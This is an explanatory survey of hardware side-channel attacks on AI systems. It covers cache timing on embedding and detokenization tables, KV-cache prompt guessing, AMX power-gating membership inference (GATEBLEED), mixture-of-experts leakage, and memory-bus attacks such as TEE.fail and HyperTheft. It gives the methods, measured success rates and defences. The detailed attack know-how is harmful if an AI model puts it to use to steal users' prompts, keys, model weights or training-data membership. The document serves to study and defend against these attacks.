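The model stores its embeddings in a table W with one row for each token. In mathematical terms, it multiplies W by a list that has a 1 in the position of the current token and zeros everywhere else. Doing this in full would mean reading the whole table only to multiply nearly all of it by zero. The software therefore goes straight to the row it needs:

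address = start of table + token number × size of a row

If a row holds 4,096 two-byte numbers, it takes up 8,192 bytes, so row 11 starts 8,192 bytes after row 10. Anyone who knows which address the program read therefore also knows the token. The model generates its answer one token at a time and feeds each new token back in as input, so the lookups reveal the answer as well as the question.

A spy program cannot see the addresses another program reads. But if both programs open the same model file, the operating system usually keeps only one copy in memory. The spy can remove a row of the embedding table from the cache, wait briefly and then time how long it takes to read the row. If the read is fast, the row is back in the cache, so the model has probably just looked up that token. This method is called Flush+Reload, and attackers had already used it to steal cryptographic keys.

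### How much text came back

The attack in *Spill The Beans* has to work quickly because the model's other data soon pushes the row out of the cache. Watching more tokens covers more of the vocabulary, but a spy that watches thousands returns to each one too late. The best results for English came from watching 150 to 250 of the most common tokens, out of about 128,000. Adiletta and Sunar recovered up to 40% of the tokens in an answer this way, but probably much less than 40% of the meaning, since the most common tokens are words such as "the", "and" and "it".

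Passwords and keys are more exposed. The group tested an API key, which gives a program access to an online service. The key was 32 random hexadecimal digits, and such strings break down into a fairly small set of tokens. The spy recovered 80–90% of the key on average when it appeared once. It recovered the whole key only when the user and the model repeated it several times and the spy watched different tokens each time.

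| Tokens watched at once | Interactions to recover 80% | Interactions to recover the whole key |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 66 |
| 100 | 4 | 33 |
| 200 | 1 | 18 |
| 400 | 2 | 9 |

A partial key may still be useful. If five hexadecimal digits are missing and the attacker knows where they belong, there are 16⁵, or about a million, possibilities. An online service can block that many login attempts if it is set up to do so.

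In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) watched the entire vocabulary, which led to missed tokens and false signals. Timing helps identify these errors because a model produces tokens at a steady pace. If it produces one every 10 milliseconds, a gap of 20 milliseconds suggests that the spy missed a token, and a signal halfway between two tokens is probably false. The group trained a language model to fill the gaps and remove the false signals, using both the timing and the surrounding words.

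The user's question is harder to reconstruct than the answer because the model processes all of the question's tokens together. The spy learns which words the question contains but not their order, so "the dog bit the man" looks the same as "the man bit the dog". A second language model uses the reconstructed answer to put the words in order.

In tests with five victim models, the average edit distance, measured in characters, was 5.2% for answers and 17.3% for questions. For questions of around 200 tokens, it rose to about two thirds. Gao and colleagues emphasise that the meaning survived even then, and report an average similarity in meaning of 98% for questions. This measure is generous, because an attacker who has the answer can often guess what the question was about. In a separate test, the second language model scored 96.9% with the cache data on the question and 91.5% with only the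 answer.

Neither attack requires administrator rights, but the spy program has to run on the victim's computer and share the model's memory. The lookups must also happen on the CPU. Gao and colleagues attacked ten popular programs for running language models. All ten leaked when the model ran on the CPU, and nine still leaked when a GPU did most of the computation, because they did the embedding lookup on the CPU. The exception, Hugging Face Transformers, did the lookup on the GPU.

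Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detokenization Leaks* that these conditions are less common, because a model that fits entirely into GPU memory usually keeps its embedding table there too, which defeats both attacks. Gao and colleagues left all settings at their defaults, so their results are good evidence that many local programs were vulnerable at the time. Whether a particular installation is vulnerable depends on its software and settings.

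Weiss and colleagues therefore targeted a later step. After the model chooses a token, the CPU looks up its text in another table, even if the model runs on a GPU. The spy program has no access to this table, but it can fill a core's cache with its own data and detect which parts the lookup displaces. It can distinguish only 64 sections of the cache, and a single observation identified the right token less than 1% of the time. The researchers then used a language model to find plausible text from the whole sequence of observations.

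On OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, the attack recovered the meaning of the opening passage in 30% of answers, compared with 62% in a controlled test. Another language model judged whether the meaning matched. The attack works wherever the embedding table is stored, but its other requirements are stricter. The spy must run on the same processor core as the victim and must first send its own questions to the same running model to learn the patterns.

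### From a desktop to a commercial service

None of these groups attacked a large commercial chatbot, which would process many users' requests together in a batch. If a batch contains 64 conversations, a spy watching the embedding table would see up to 64 tokens at every step and could not tell which user each belonged to. The steady rhythm that helped Gao and colleagues correct errors would not separate the conversations either. Parts of an API key might still stand out because they are rare in ordinary text. TIMESLICE-SANDWICH would measure the load of the whole batch, which might help identify the model but not an individual user's request. Kim and colleagues tested it only on models in training.

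Large services also tend to keep the embedding table in GPU memory, where a spy program on the CPU cannot observe the lookups. Most importantly, a large model can occupy all the GPUs in a server, so its operator rents or owns the whole machine and no other customer can run a program on it. This prevents other customers from carrying out any of the attacks described so far in this section, as well as GATEBLEED, which uses a chip's power-saving features to learn about training data. It does not protect against a malicious program among the operator's own software.

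Smaller companies often rent one GPU in a server that contains several. This prevents time slicing between customers, but their GPUs still share the server's main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, used this memory to spy on a language model from a neighbouring GPU. Whenever a GPU writes to main memory, the server checks which addresses it may use by consulting tables that are also in main memory. Writing to many different places requires more table lookups, which slow the neighbour's reads. At the same data rate of 4 gigabytes per second, a victim that spread its data over a large area slowed the attacker's reads by 80 nanoseconds more than one that kept reusing a small area.

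A model that keeps some of its data in main memory writes to it the whole time it is generating an answer, so the length of the slowdown shows the length of the answer. The group's estimates ranked answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. For models whose refusals are shorter than their normal answers, the attack could also distinguish refusals from normal answers with up to 95.5% accuracy. The full attack worked on only about two thirds of newly started victim programs, mostly because it had trouble separating one answer from the next.

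Song and colleagues also tested vLLM and LMCache, two programs that commercial services use to run language models. Both sent data to main memory in short bursts, and the researchers found no usable signal. The risk is therefore greatest for companies that run a model too large for their rented GPU.

A different kind of cache, the key-value (KV) cache, poses a more direct risk to commercial services. Many services use it to store intermediate results for each prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same words, so the second reply starts sooner. An attacker can guess the beginning of someone else's prompt, send it and see whether the reply starts unusually quickly. *Spill The Beans* cites earlier research that reconstructed private prompts in this way. The KV cache is a software feature, so neither renting a whole machine nor keeping the embedding table on the GPU prevents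 the attack. The operator has to keep separate caches for different customers and repeat the computation when their prompts begin with the same words.

### What isolation costs

The simplest defence is to give each customer separate hardware, but this is expensive. Five customers who each keep a GPU busy for a fifth of the time could in principle share one, whereas complete separation requires five. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes this as a basic trade-off for cloud providers between using hardware efficiently and keeping customers apart.

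Customers on separate GPUs can avoid the main-memory attack if the provider connects them to different memory controllers. In tests by Song and colleagues, this reduced the slowdown from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one nanosecond. Their test server had six GPUs but only two processors, each with its own memory, so it could probably have hosted only two customers who do not trust each other. The group also tested a method that makes the victim's memory use look the same regardless of its work, and the attacker could then do no better than guess.

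If customers do share a GPU, the provider can give every program time slices of equal length. Kim and colleagues recommend this against TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, since the attacker would then always measure the same value. It wastes GPU time when programs have little to do, so a program with 0.5 milliseconds of work in a 2-millisecond slice would leave the GPU idle for three quarters of it. Limiting access to precise timing functions would waste less GPU time, but attackers may find other ways to measure time.

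One defense against Flush+Reload is for each program to load its own copy of the model instead of sharing one. In Gao and colleagues' tests, this made loading 17% slower and increased memory use by nearly 32% when two or more copies were running. The operating system must also not merge identical memory pages, or the programs would share the model again. Another option is to divide the CPU's cache between programs, but Intel generally offers this only on server processors, not on the desktop computers where many people run local models.

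Constant-time lookup addresses the cause of the leak by making the program's memory accesses the same for every token. The program reads the entire embedding table each time and keeps only the row it needs. With 128,000 rows of 8,192 bytes, that means reading about a gigabyte instead of 8 kilobytes. A computer that reads 50 gigabytes per second would need about 20 milliseconds per lookup, which limits the model to about 50 tokens per second even if all its other work takes no time. Adiletta and Sunar mention this approach but leave open whether it is practical. They also suggest hiding the real lookups among random ones, which takes less time but gives weaker protection.

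Moving the table to the GPU is faster but needs a gigabyte of spare GPU memory. It prevents CPU-based attacks on the table, although Gao and colleagues expect that attacks on the GPU's own cache may become possible. Designers can also compute embeddings from the token number instead of using a table. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) mentions this defence, but shows that a machine's operator can still recover text from models that save time by skipping inactive neurons.

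None of these changes to the embedding table stops the attack by Weiss and colleagues, because it targets the conversion of tokens back into text. Preventing two programs from running on the same core at once would block the attack, but can reduce the processor's performance by 25–35%. Periodically rearranging the text table slows the processor less, but the attacker can learn the new arrangement with about 250 questions, which took roughly six minutes in the group's tests.

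## Learning what a model was trained on from a chip's power saving

A program that shares a processor core with a model may also be able to find out what data the model was trained on months earlier. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) showed this by timing how long part of an Intel processor takes to power up. Most of the group works at North Carolina State University, and one author worked at Intel Labs, which helped fund the research.

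### How long the matrix unit takes to wake up

Intel has built a small AI accelerator, called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), into each core of its Xeon server processors since the fourth generation. AMX can do 1,024 eight-bit multiplications and additions per clock cycle. When no program is using it, the processor cuts the power to parts of it. This common technique, called power gating, saves energy, but AMX has to power up again before its next multiplication.

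Intel had not documented how AMX saves power. Kalyanapu and colleagues left pauses of different lengths between single AMX multiplications and found five distinct delays.

| State of AMX | Clock cycles | Time at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 50 | 0.025 microseconds |
| Cold 1 | 600 | 0.3 microseconds |
| Cold 2 | 6,000 | 3 microseconds |
| Cold 3 | 9,000 | 4.5 microseconds |
| Cold 4 | 20,000 | 10 microseconds |

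The processor drew 142.08 watts with AMX warm and 138.49 watts with AMX in its coldest state. The steps in power matched the steps in delay, which suggested that power gating caused the delays. The delays also remained when the group switched off the processor's other power-saving features or fixed its clock speed.

The delay therefore shows how recently a program on that core used AMX. A spy program runs one AMX multiplication and times it. If it takes 50 cycles, the unit was in use moments ago, and if it takes 20,000, the unit has been idle for a while. The measurement powers up the unit, so the spy program has to wait for it to power down before measuring again.

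### Why familiar records take a shorter path

Most networks send every input through all their layers, so they use AMX in much the same way each time. But not all inputs need the same amount of computation, as Li, Liu and colleagues explain in *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (2022), and early-exit networks use this to save work. After an intermediate layer, such a network makes a provisional prediction and calculates its confidence. If the confidence is above a threshold, the network returns that prediction and skips the remaining layers.

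Training fits the weights to the training records, so a model is usually more confident about them than about similar records it was not trained on. Training records therefore tend to exit early. AMX is then idle and powers down, which makes the next AMX multiplication slow, whereas after a full run it is still powered up. A slow multiplication thus suggests that the model was confident and exited early, which in turn suggests that the record was in the training data.

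An early exit makes the model reply sooner, so without protection an attacker could detect one by timing the reply. A common defence is padding, in which the program runs filler instructions after an early exit until the usual time has passed. Kalyanapu and colleagues assumed that their targets used padding. Padding doesn't stop their attack because the filler instructions don't use AMX, so the AMX unit powers down while they run.

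### From a delay to a guess

In this invented example, the attacker first sends practice inputs and finds that the AMX multiplication takes an average of 9,000 cycles after an early exit and 5,000 after a full run, each with a standard deviation of 1,000. The attacker sets the threshold at the midpoint, 7,000 cycles, as the group did in its own experiment. If the delays follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of measurements fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Repeating each query four times and averaging the delays halves the standard deviation and reduces the errors to about one in 30,000.

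The attacker then tests four records:

| Record | Average delay | Path | Attacker's guess | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,400 | Early exit | In training data | In training data |
| B | 4,700 | Full run | Not in training data | Not in training data |
| C | 5,200 | Full run | Not in training data | In training data |
| D | 8,900 | Early exit | In training data | Not in training data |

The attacker has identified all four paths correctly but is wrong about C, which was a difficult training record, and D, which was new but easy. More measurements would not correct these errors.

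### What the group tested

One target was a six-layer network that classifies handwritten digits and can exit after the second layer. In 20,000 trials, the attack identified whether the network had exited early 99.72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two equally common paths. The signal was weaker when an early exit skipped fewer layers. With two skipped layers, a randomly chosen early exit produced a clearer signal than a randomly chosen full run 85% of the time.

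The other was a small language model with 24 layers and an exit after the twelfth. Its training set had 784 English sentences and its test set 300, according to *GateBleed*, the slides for a conference talk by Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues (2025). The attack identified the path every time. It recognised 78% of the training sentences and wrongly flagged 16% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 81%. Since it made no mistakes about the path, its errors in recognising training sentences presumably have the same cause as those for C and D.

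If half of the tested sentences came from the training data, guessing would be right 50% of the time. But the group also reports that 89% of the flagged sentences were training sentences. An even split would have made that figure 83%, so training sentences probably made up closer to 62% of the test set. An attacker who always answered "in the training data" would then be right 62% of the time.

An attacker searching for a few training records among many others would get much less reliable answers. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 patient records were in a model's training data. At the reported rates, the attack would flag 78 of them along with 1,584 others, so fewer than 5% of the flagged records would have been in the training data. The result is more useful when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that a particular record was used.

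The model was also an unusually easy target. Going by its published dimensions, it had about 9 million weights outside its embedding table, or 12,000 for each training sentence, so it could probably memorise much of its training data. Large language models train on far more text per weight, which should make it harder to tell text they were trained on from text they weren't.

In a follow-up article, also titled *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues attribute the 81% result to a "billion-param LLM", which does not fit those dimensions. They call the language-model results upper bounds. They also report 99% accuracy for membership inference on the digit classifier, but the original paper gives detailed rates only for identifying which path an input took. That does not establish whether the input was in the training data, because a good digit classifier is confident about most new digits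 too, so many of those should also exit early.

*Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*, a press release from NC State, describes an attack that reveals only whether a model probably trained on a record the attacker already has. The attack does not extract the training data, although the title could suggest that it does. The result can still matter, for example to an author who suspects a company of using their book.

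### Which expert answered

The group used the same delay to find out which sub-network, or expert, a mixture-of-experts model had used. Their model had two experts and used one for each input, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The larger expert had 24 layers and kept AMX busy longer than the smaller one, which had between 10 and 22.

| Difference in layers | Correct expert identified |
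|---|---|
| 8 or more | 100% |
| 7 | 98% |
| 6 | 96% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 46% |

Many published models use experts of equal size, which would be hard to tell apart with this method. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) used other signals to attack such models, including DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 64 experts per layer and chooses six for each token. When the model reads a prompt, each expert processes all its tokens together, so its running time shows how many it received. Prompts about haemophilia and the common cold produced clearly different loads on 353 of the model's 1,664 experts, while prompts about liver and colon cancer did so on only 85. When the model writes its answer, it processes one token at a time, so the chosen experts give clues to each token.

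In tests with synthetic medical records, Ding and colleagues inferred patients' private details with up to 99.8% success and reconstructed 92.8% of the model's responses. On a CPU, the attacking program had to run on the same core as the model and share a software library with it. On a GPU, it needed the shared library and access to performance counters. *PolicySniff* also exploits the way experts run one after another, but does not use these counters. It targets an AI agent's authorisation settings instead of a user's text.

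Expert choices reveal so much because a model makes new ones in every layer. For each token, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chooses four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts, so one layer can provide up to 15 bits of information and all 24 can provide up to 363. Some of that information is repeated across layers, but identifying one of the model's 201,088 tokens takes fewer than 18 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 91.2% of tokens in 32-token passages from these choices alone. They assumed that the attacker had a complete record of the choices, which GATEBLEED does not provide because it reveals only whether the larger or the smaller expert ran.

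### Access and distance

To attack a model, the attacker has to send it queries and run an ordinary program on the same processor core. The attacker needs no administrator rights, shared memory or access to the model's outputs. The delays also appear when the model runs inside Intel SGX, a protected area for sensitive programs.

The model must also use AMX differently for different inputs. Kalyanapu and colleagues found more than a dozen places in popular AI software where an internal decision determines whether AMX runs. In the follow-up, they caution that such code is necessary for an attack but not sufficient. Akinsanya and Brennan (2026) likewise point out in *FedLeaks* that not all adaptive networks are vulnerable to timing attacks.

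The evidence for attacks over a network is weaker. The language model's total running time differed by about 500,000 cycles, or a quarter of a millisecond, between sentences it was trained on and other sentences. A remote attacker might be able to measure that difference, but the group reports no accuracy for membership inference over a network. An operator could remove the difference by holding back every reply until a fixed time has passed.

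Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Intel AMX Power Gating*, also used the AMX delay to read secret data from a server's memory over a network. They combined it with Spectre, an attack that tricks a processor into briefly using data it should not access. They made AMX wake up only if a secret bit had a certain value, then inferred the bit from the timing of the server's next reply. This leaked one bit every 15 seconds over a single network link in normal use. The attack requires server software with a particular flaw, and the group had found no such software in the wild.

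The large delay makes this possible. Reply times on that link varied by about 30,000 cycles, and averaging 500 replies reduces the variation to about 1,300, so a difference of 20,000 cycles stands out. Waking AVX-512, an older arithmetic unit in Intel processors, takes only about 150 extra cycles, which the remaining noise would hide. But on a longer route where reply times varied by a millisecond, reducing the noise to a tenth of the AMX signal would take about a million replies. With a 20-millisecond pause before each one for AMX to cool, a single bit would take more than five hours.

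### Why hiding confidence scores does not help

Earlier membership inference attacks usually relied on the confidence scores that a model returns with its answers. Operators can prevent this by rounding the scores, adding noise to them or returning only the answer. An attacker who measures AMX doesn't need these scores, and the defenses don't change the decision to exit early, because the network still bases it on its exact internal confidence.

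Kalyanapu and colleagues also dismiss differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence a model. Their argument holds if the operator only adds noise to the outputs, but it is less convincing if the noise is added during training, because the limit then applies to the weights and everything the model computes from them, including the exit. None of the models they describe was trained this way, so how much such training would help against this attack is unknown.

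### Fixes and their costs

An attacker learns nothing from the delay if AMX is always in the same power state when a program uses it. The group measured the overhead of several ways to ensure this.

| Fix | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AMX warm | up to 12% | none |
| Hold it in state Cold 1 | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Hold it in state Cold 2 | 5% | 11.1% |
| Keep it in the coldest state | none | 35% |
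| Reset it when the core changes programs, under 10 times a second | under 2% | under 2% |
| Reset it when the core changes programs, 1,000 times a second | 11.6% | 30% |

The group recommends that the operating system put AMX into its coldest state when the core switches from the model to the spy program, so that the spy always measures the longest delay. This stops the attacks on models with little overhead if switches are rare, but it does not stop the Spectre attack.

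Another option is to change the model's software. The program could run AMX multiplications as filler after an early exit, but this would use up much of the energy that the early exit saves. A mixture-of-experts model could run all its experts every time and discard the results it doesn't need, but a model that normally uses two of 16 experts would then do eight times as much expert computation.

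The group reported its findings to Intel between May 2023 and May 2024. Intel confirmed them and, according to Kalyanapu and colleagues, completed a thorough security investigation. In June 2024, Lenovo released a firmware update for its servers that removes the two coldest states, apparently without intending to fix this problem. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.5 has the same effect. Both block the Spectre attack over the network, but the attacks on models still work because three states remain.

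### Zeros, GPUs and other accelerators

AMX also leaks information by multiplying faster when many of the numbers are zero. In *THOR*, several of the same researchers (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) measured about 54,000 cycles for 1,000 multiplications without zeros and 38,700 when all the numbers were zero. They used this difference to find out which of 64 weights in a single-layer network were zero.

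The attacker sends a random pattern of zeros and non-zeros, then sends it again with the zeros and non-zeros swapped, and notes which takes longer. A non-zero input adds time only if its weight is also non-zero. Over many pairs, the slower pattern has non-zero inputs more often at positions with non-zero weights, but has zero and non-zero inputs about equally often at positions with zero weights. After 50 minutes, the attack had correctly classified all 64 weights as zero or non-zero, but it did not recover the values of the non-zero weights.

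*FeatureBleed* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to Nvidia's A100. The attacker sends a patient's identifier to a medical model, which looks up private data about the patient. This data affects how many zeros occur in the computation, and so how long the reply takes. The attacker then guesses which of ten types of surgery the patient had undergone. These guesses were right 61% of the time on AMX and 70% on the A100, compared with 10% for random guessing. But the attacker also used the model's answer and other known facts about the patient, so timing may account for only part of the success.

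The A100 result is also hard to reconcile with Gregersen and colleagues' experiments, where the choice of values did not affect that chip's running time. Intel and Nvidia confirmed the findings of Asher and colleagues but said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, and recommended software defences. Holding every reply until the longest possible running time has passed made the system 7.24% slower on average. This delay works here because the attacker sees only the reply time.

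FeatureBleed depends on zeros rather than on power gating, so it does not show that GPUs share AMX's weakness. Kalyanapu and colleagues leave open whether other accelerators built into processor cores share it. Designers may soon use power gating more widely, since *ReGate* (2025) proposes it for many parts of dedicated AI chips. *ReGate* lets software turn power gating off while the chip processes sensitive data, because larger swings in power could also help attackers who measure power directly.

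## Reading memory traffic to defeat confidential computing

Nvidia recommends confidential computing to customers who worry about time slicing or power readings on a shared GPU. Confidential computing runs a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. In October 2025, researchers mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that an operator can fake this protection using TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory.

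### What confidential computing promises

On an ordinary rented server, prompts, answers and weights pass through memory unencrypted, so anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that divides a server into virtual machines) can copy them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects against this. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator never has, detects tampering with that memory, and issues a signed statement about the software it has loaded.

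Customers need this statement, the attestation, because they cannot inspect the machine themselves. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its software into a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes, then signs the fingerprint. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and sends secrets only if both checks succeed. A hospital, for example, could store its encrypted model on the server and hand over the key after the checks. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes this as a separation of roles in which the cloud company runs the chip, the chip maker secures it and the customer controls the data.

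### Why a protected GPU needs a protected CPU

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia publishes few details about the system, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from patents, driver code and experiments.

Nvidia burns a secret into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to create a signing key. It uses the key to sign a report of up to 64 measurements, which a verification program compares with Nvidia's list of correct values. A chain of certificates links the signing key to Nvidia.

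The GPU's report shows that the GPU is genuine and in the right state. But the program that verifies the report runs on the CPU, inside the confidential virtual machine. This virtual machine also holds all the code and data before they go to the GPU, and it can configure the GPU. Nvidia's protection therefore works only with a CPU that has its own protection, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. A customer has to check two reports, one from the CPU about the virtual machine and one from the GPU. If the CPU's report is false, the GPU's report is worth little, because the customer no longer knows which program requested it or where the data will go.

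The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange, but Gu and colleagues found two leaks, neither of which exposed weights or prompts. The system encrypted the content of commands to the GPU but left much of the accompanying information readable, so an observer could follow which operations were in progress. Transfers of 4,096 bytes also took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, which could reveal how much data was moving.

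### How encrypted memory reveals repeats

TEE.fail exploits the way the CPU encrypts its memory. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, give the general formula:

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, with m = T(a)

Here v is the value the program stores, a is its address in memory, and c is the ciphertext, the encrypted value sent to the memory chips. T turns the address into a mask m, P is encryption with the secret key, and ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The encryption is deterministic because the formula has no input that changes with every write, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

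In this invented example, a program writes five numbers to memory. The last column shows what the ciphertexts might look like if the processor also mixed in a counter that went up with every write.

| Write | Address | Value | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 9C | 9C |
| 2 | A | 5 | 9C | 17 |
| 3 | A | 8 | 41 | E2 |
| 4 | B | 5 | D6 | 7A |
| 5 | A | 5 | 9C | 30 |

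An observer sees the addresses and the ciphertexts but not the values. With deterministic encryption, they can tell that writes 1, 2 and 5 stored the same number and that write 3 stored a different one. They cannot tell that write 4 also stored a 5, because it went to a different address. If they know from the source code that the program always stores a 5 first, they also know that writes 2 and 5 stored a 5. In this way, they can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and the values they represent without learning the encryption key. With the counter, no ciphertext repeats, so the dictionary is useless.

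Real processors encrypt blocks of 16 bytes, so a repeat means all 16 bytes were the same. Chip makers accept this weakness to protect more memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that Intel's earlier TEE for PCs avoided deterministic encryption but protected no more than 512 megabytes, while the server version supports a terabyte. Counters take up space and time. An eight-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data, for example, would occupy 125 gigabytes of that terabyte.

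### From repeats to forged statements

Chuang and colleagues used the repeats to recover the key behind Intel's attestation. To create a common type of digital signature, a processor picks a one-time secret number k and does a long calculation with it on an elliptic curve. To save time, the software prepares a small table of intermediate results, splits k into short pieces and looks up the entry for each piece. If each piece is two bits long, the table has four entries, numbered 0 to 3. An attacker who has a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts can recognise which entries the software uses. If the software uses entries 2, 1 and 3, that part of k is 10 01 11 in binary.

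Once the attacker has k, a single signature is enough to calculate the private key d:

d = (s · k − h) / r

The numbers r and s make up the signature, and h is the hash of the signed message. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed large number. Anyone who has the message and the signature knows h, r and s, so k is the only missing value.

Programmers often protect such calculations by making them take the same time whatever the key is. This did not stop the attack, which reads values rather than measuring times. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the group recovered signing keys from a version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that was written to run in constant time. AMD had recently added a feature that hides ciphertexts from a malicious hypervisor, but it does not hide them from someone who observes the memory traffic directly.

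The Intel key was especially valuable because both of Intel's TEEs, SGX and TDX, depend on it. Intel certifies one such key for each machine, and the machine uses it to certify a second key, which signs the attestations. With the first key, Chuang and colleagues could create their own second key and sign any statement they liked, on any computer. The machine they took the first key from had the status "UpToDate", which a customer would normally take to mean it was safe.

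The group then attacked AI workloads built on dstack, software from the cloud platform Phala Network for running ordinary programs in a TDX virtual machine. They signed a false statement about the CPU and presented a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own. Two dstack applications, one for hosting data-science notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no TEE protection. A customer would have seen two valid signatures and sent prompts or weights to a machine whose operator could read everything. The attack did not break the GPU's encryption or touch its memory.

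The attacker can do the physical work once, on their own machine, and then use the key to misrepresent other machines. This favours a dishonest operator, who chooses which machine the customer connects to. An outsider with a stolen key would still have to redirect the customer's connection before a false statement would be useful.

Better protection for the attestation key would not solve the problem either. Secret, a blockchain network that keeps transactions private, shares one master key among all the machines that confirm transactions. Chuang and colleagues read a machine's private key directly from its TEE and used it to obtain the master key, without needing Intel's attestation key. An attacker could try the same with any key that a confidential virtual machine uses, including one that decrypts a model's weights.

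### What the attack requires

The attacker needs physical access to the server's memory to observe the traffic, and control of the operating system to decide where the protected program's data is stored and to follow the program step by step. An operator has both, unlike a co-tenant, who normally has neither. The equipment cost less than $1,000. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues had already attacked a TEE by observing memory traffic, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, but they used only the addresses, which the processor does not encrypt. Chuang and colleagues cite that paper for an equipment price of about $170,000. Defenders of TEEs can therefore no longer argue that physical attacks are too expensive to matter outside a laboratory.

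TEE.fail followed two similar attacks that researchers published a few weeks earlier.

| Attack | Type of memory | What the attacker does | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Reads ciphertexts | under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory accesses | under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Reads ciphertexts | under $1,000 |

WireTap came from largely the same group as TEE.fail and used the same kind of dictionary against SGX. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, WireTap obtained a signing key in less than 45 minutes. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is an active attack. It makes two addresses point to the same memory location, so the attacker can read and change protected data through the second address. KU Leuven says limited access to a server's motherboard is enough to carry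 out the attack.

Both earlier attacks worked only on older servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the newer attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6. This matters for AI because Nvidia's GPU protection relies on the confidential virtual machines that these newer processors provide, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains.

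### Inferring weights from ciphertexts

TEE.fail exposes a model indirectly, by stealing keys. A year earlier, Yuan and colleagues had used repeated ciphertexts to copy the model itself. Suppose a program stores the outputs of three neurons one after another at the same address, and they are 0, 0 and 4. The first two ciphertexts match and the third differs. Since ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, the match suggests that the first two sums were negative. The sign of each sum depends on the weights, so the match gives the attacker information about them. A full run of a model yields millions of such observations.

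These observations contain too little information to calculate each weight, so HyperTheft generates different weights that perform the same task. The attacker trains many networks on related tasks and records which ciphertexts repeat in each one. They then use these examples to train another network, called a hypernetwork, to turn a record of repeats into a working set of weights. For example, to copy a model that diagnoses one disease from chest X-rays, the attacker could train the first networks on X-rays of other diseases. They don't need to know the victim model's architecture, query the model or have any of its training data.

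HyperTheft needs one recorded run of the victim to produce a model that answers a yes-or-no question. For a victim with ten classes, it needs at least ten runs and produces ten models, each of which recognises one class. HyperTheft generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which reached between 77% and 97% accuracy. Guessing can reach 50% on a yes-or-no question. If ten such models were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all ten would be right on only about 35% of inputs, although an attacker could do better by choosing the most confident answer.

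Yuan and colleagues justify HyperTheft by arguing that as few as one to five wrong weights out of ten million can ruin a network. That figure comes from attacks that deliberately seek the most damaging changes. Random errors do much less harm, and Qaiss and colleagues still got a working copy with slightly wrong weights. But HyperTheft has another advantage because it works without knowledge of the network's architecture.

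Yuan and colleagues tested only the analysis, assuming that the attacker had already collected the ciphertexts with existing tools. The models ran on a CPU, where intermediate results pass through the server's main memory. A large language model in a protected GPU keeps most of these results in the GPU's own memory, so an observer of the server's memory would not see them. *Cipher Steal* (2025), a follow-up, uses the same approach to recover a model's inputs instead of its weights.

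### Whether physical attacks should count

AMD and Intel do not regard any of these attacks as flaws in their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no countermeasures, because physical attacks are outside the scope of its TEE. Intel's *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks* takes the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, which Intel kept after TEE.fail. Intel says it described the limits of this type of encryption in 2021. Its newer processors offer an additional integrity check that helps against redirected memory accesses, as in Battering RAM, but not against an attacker who only reads memory. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a software update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory.

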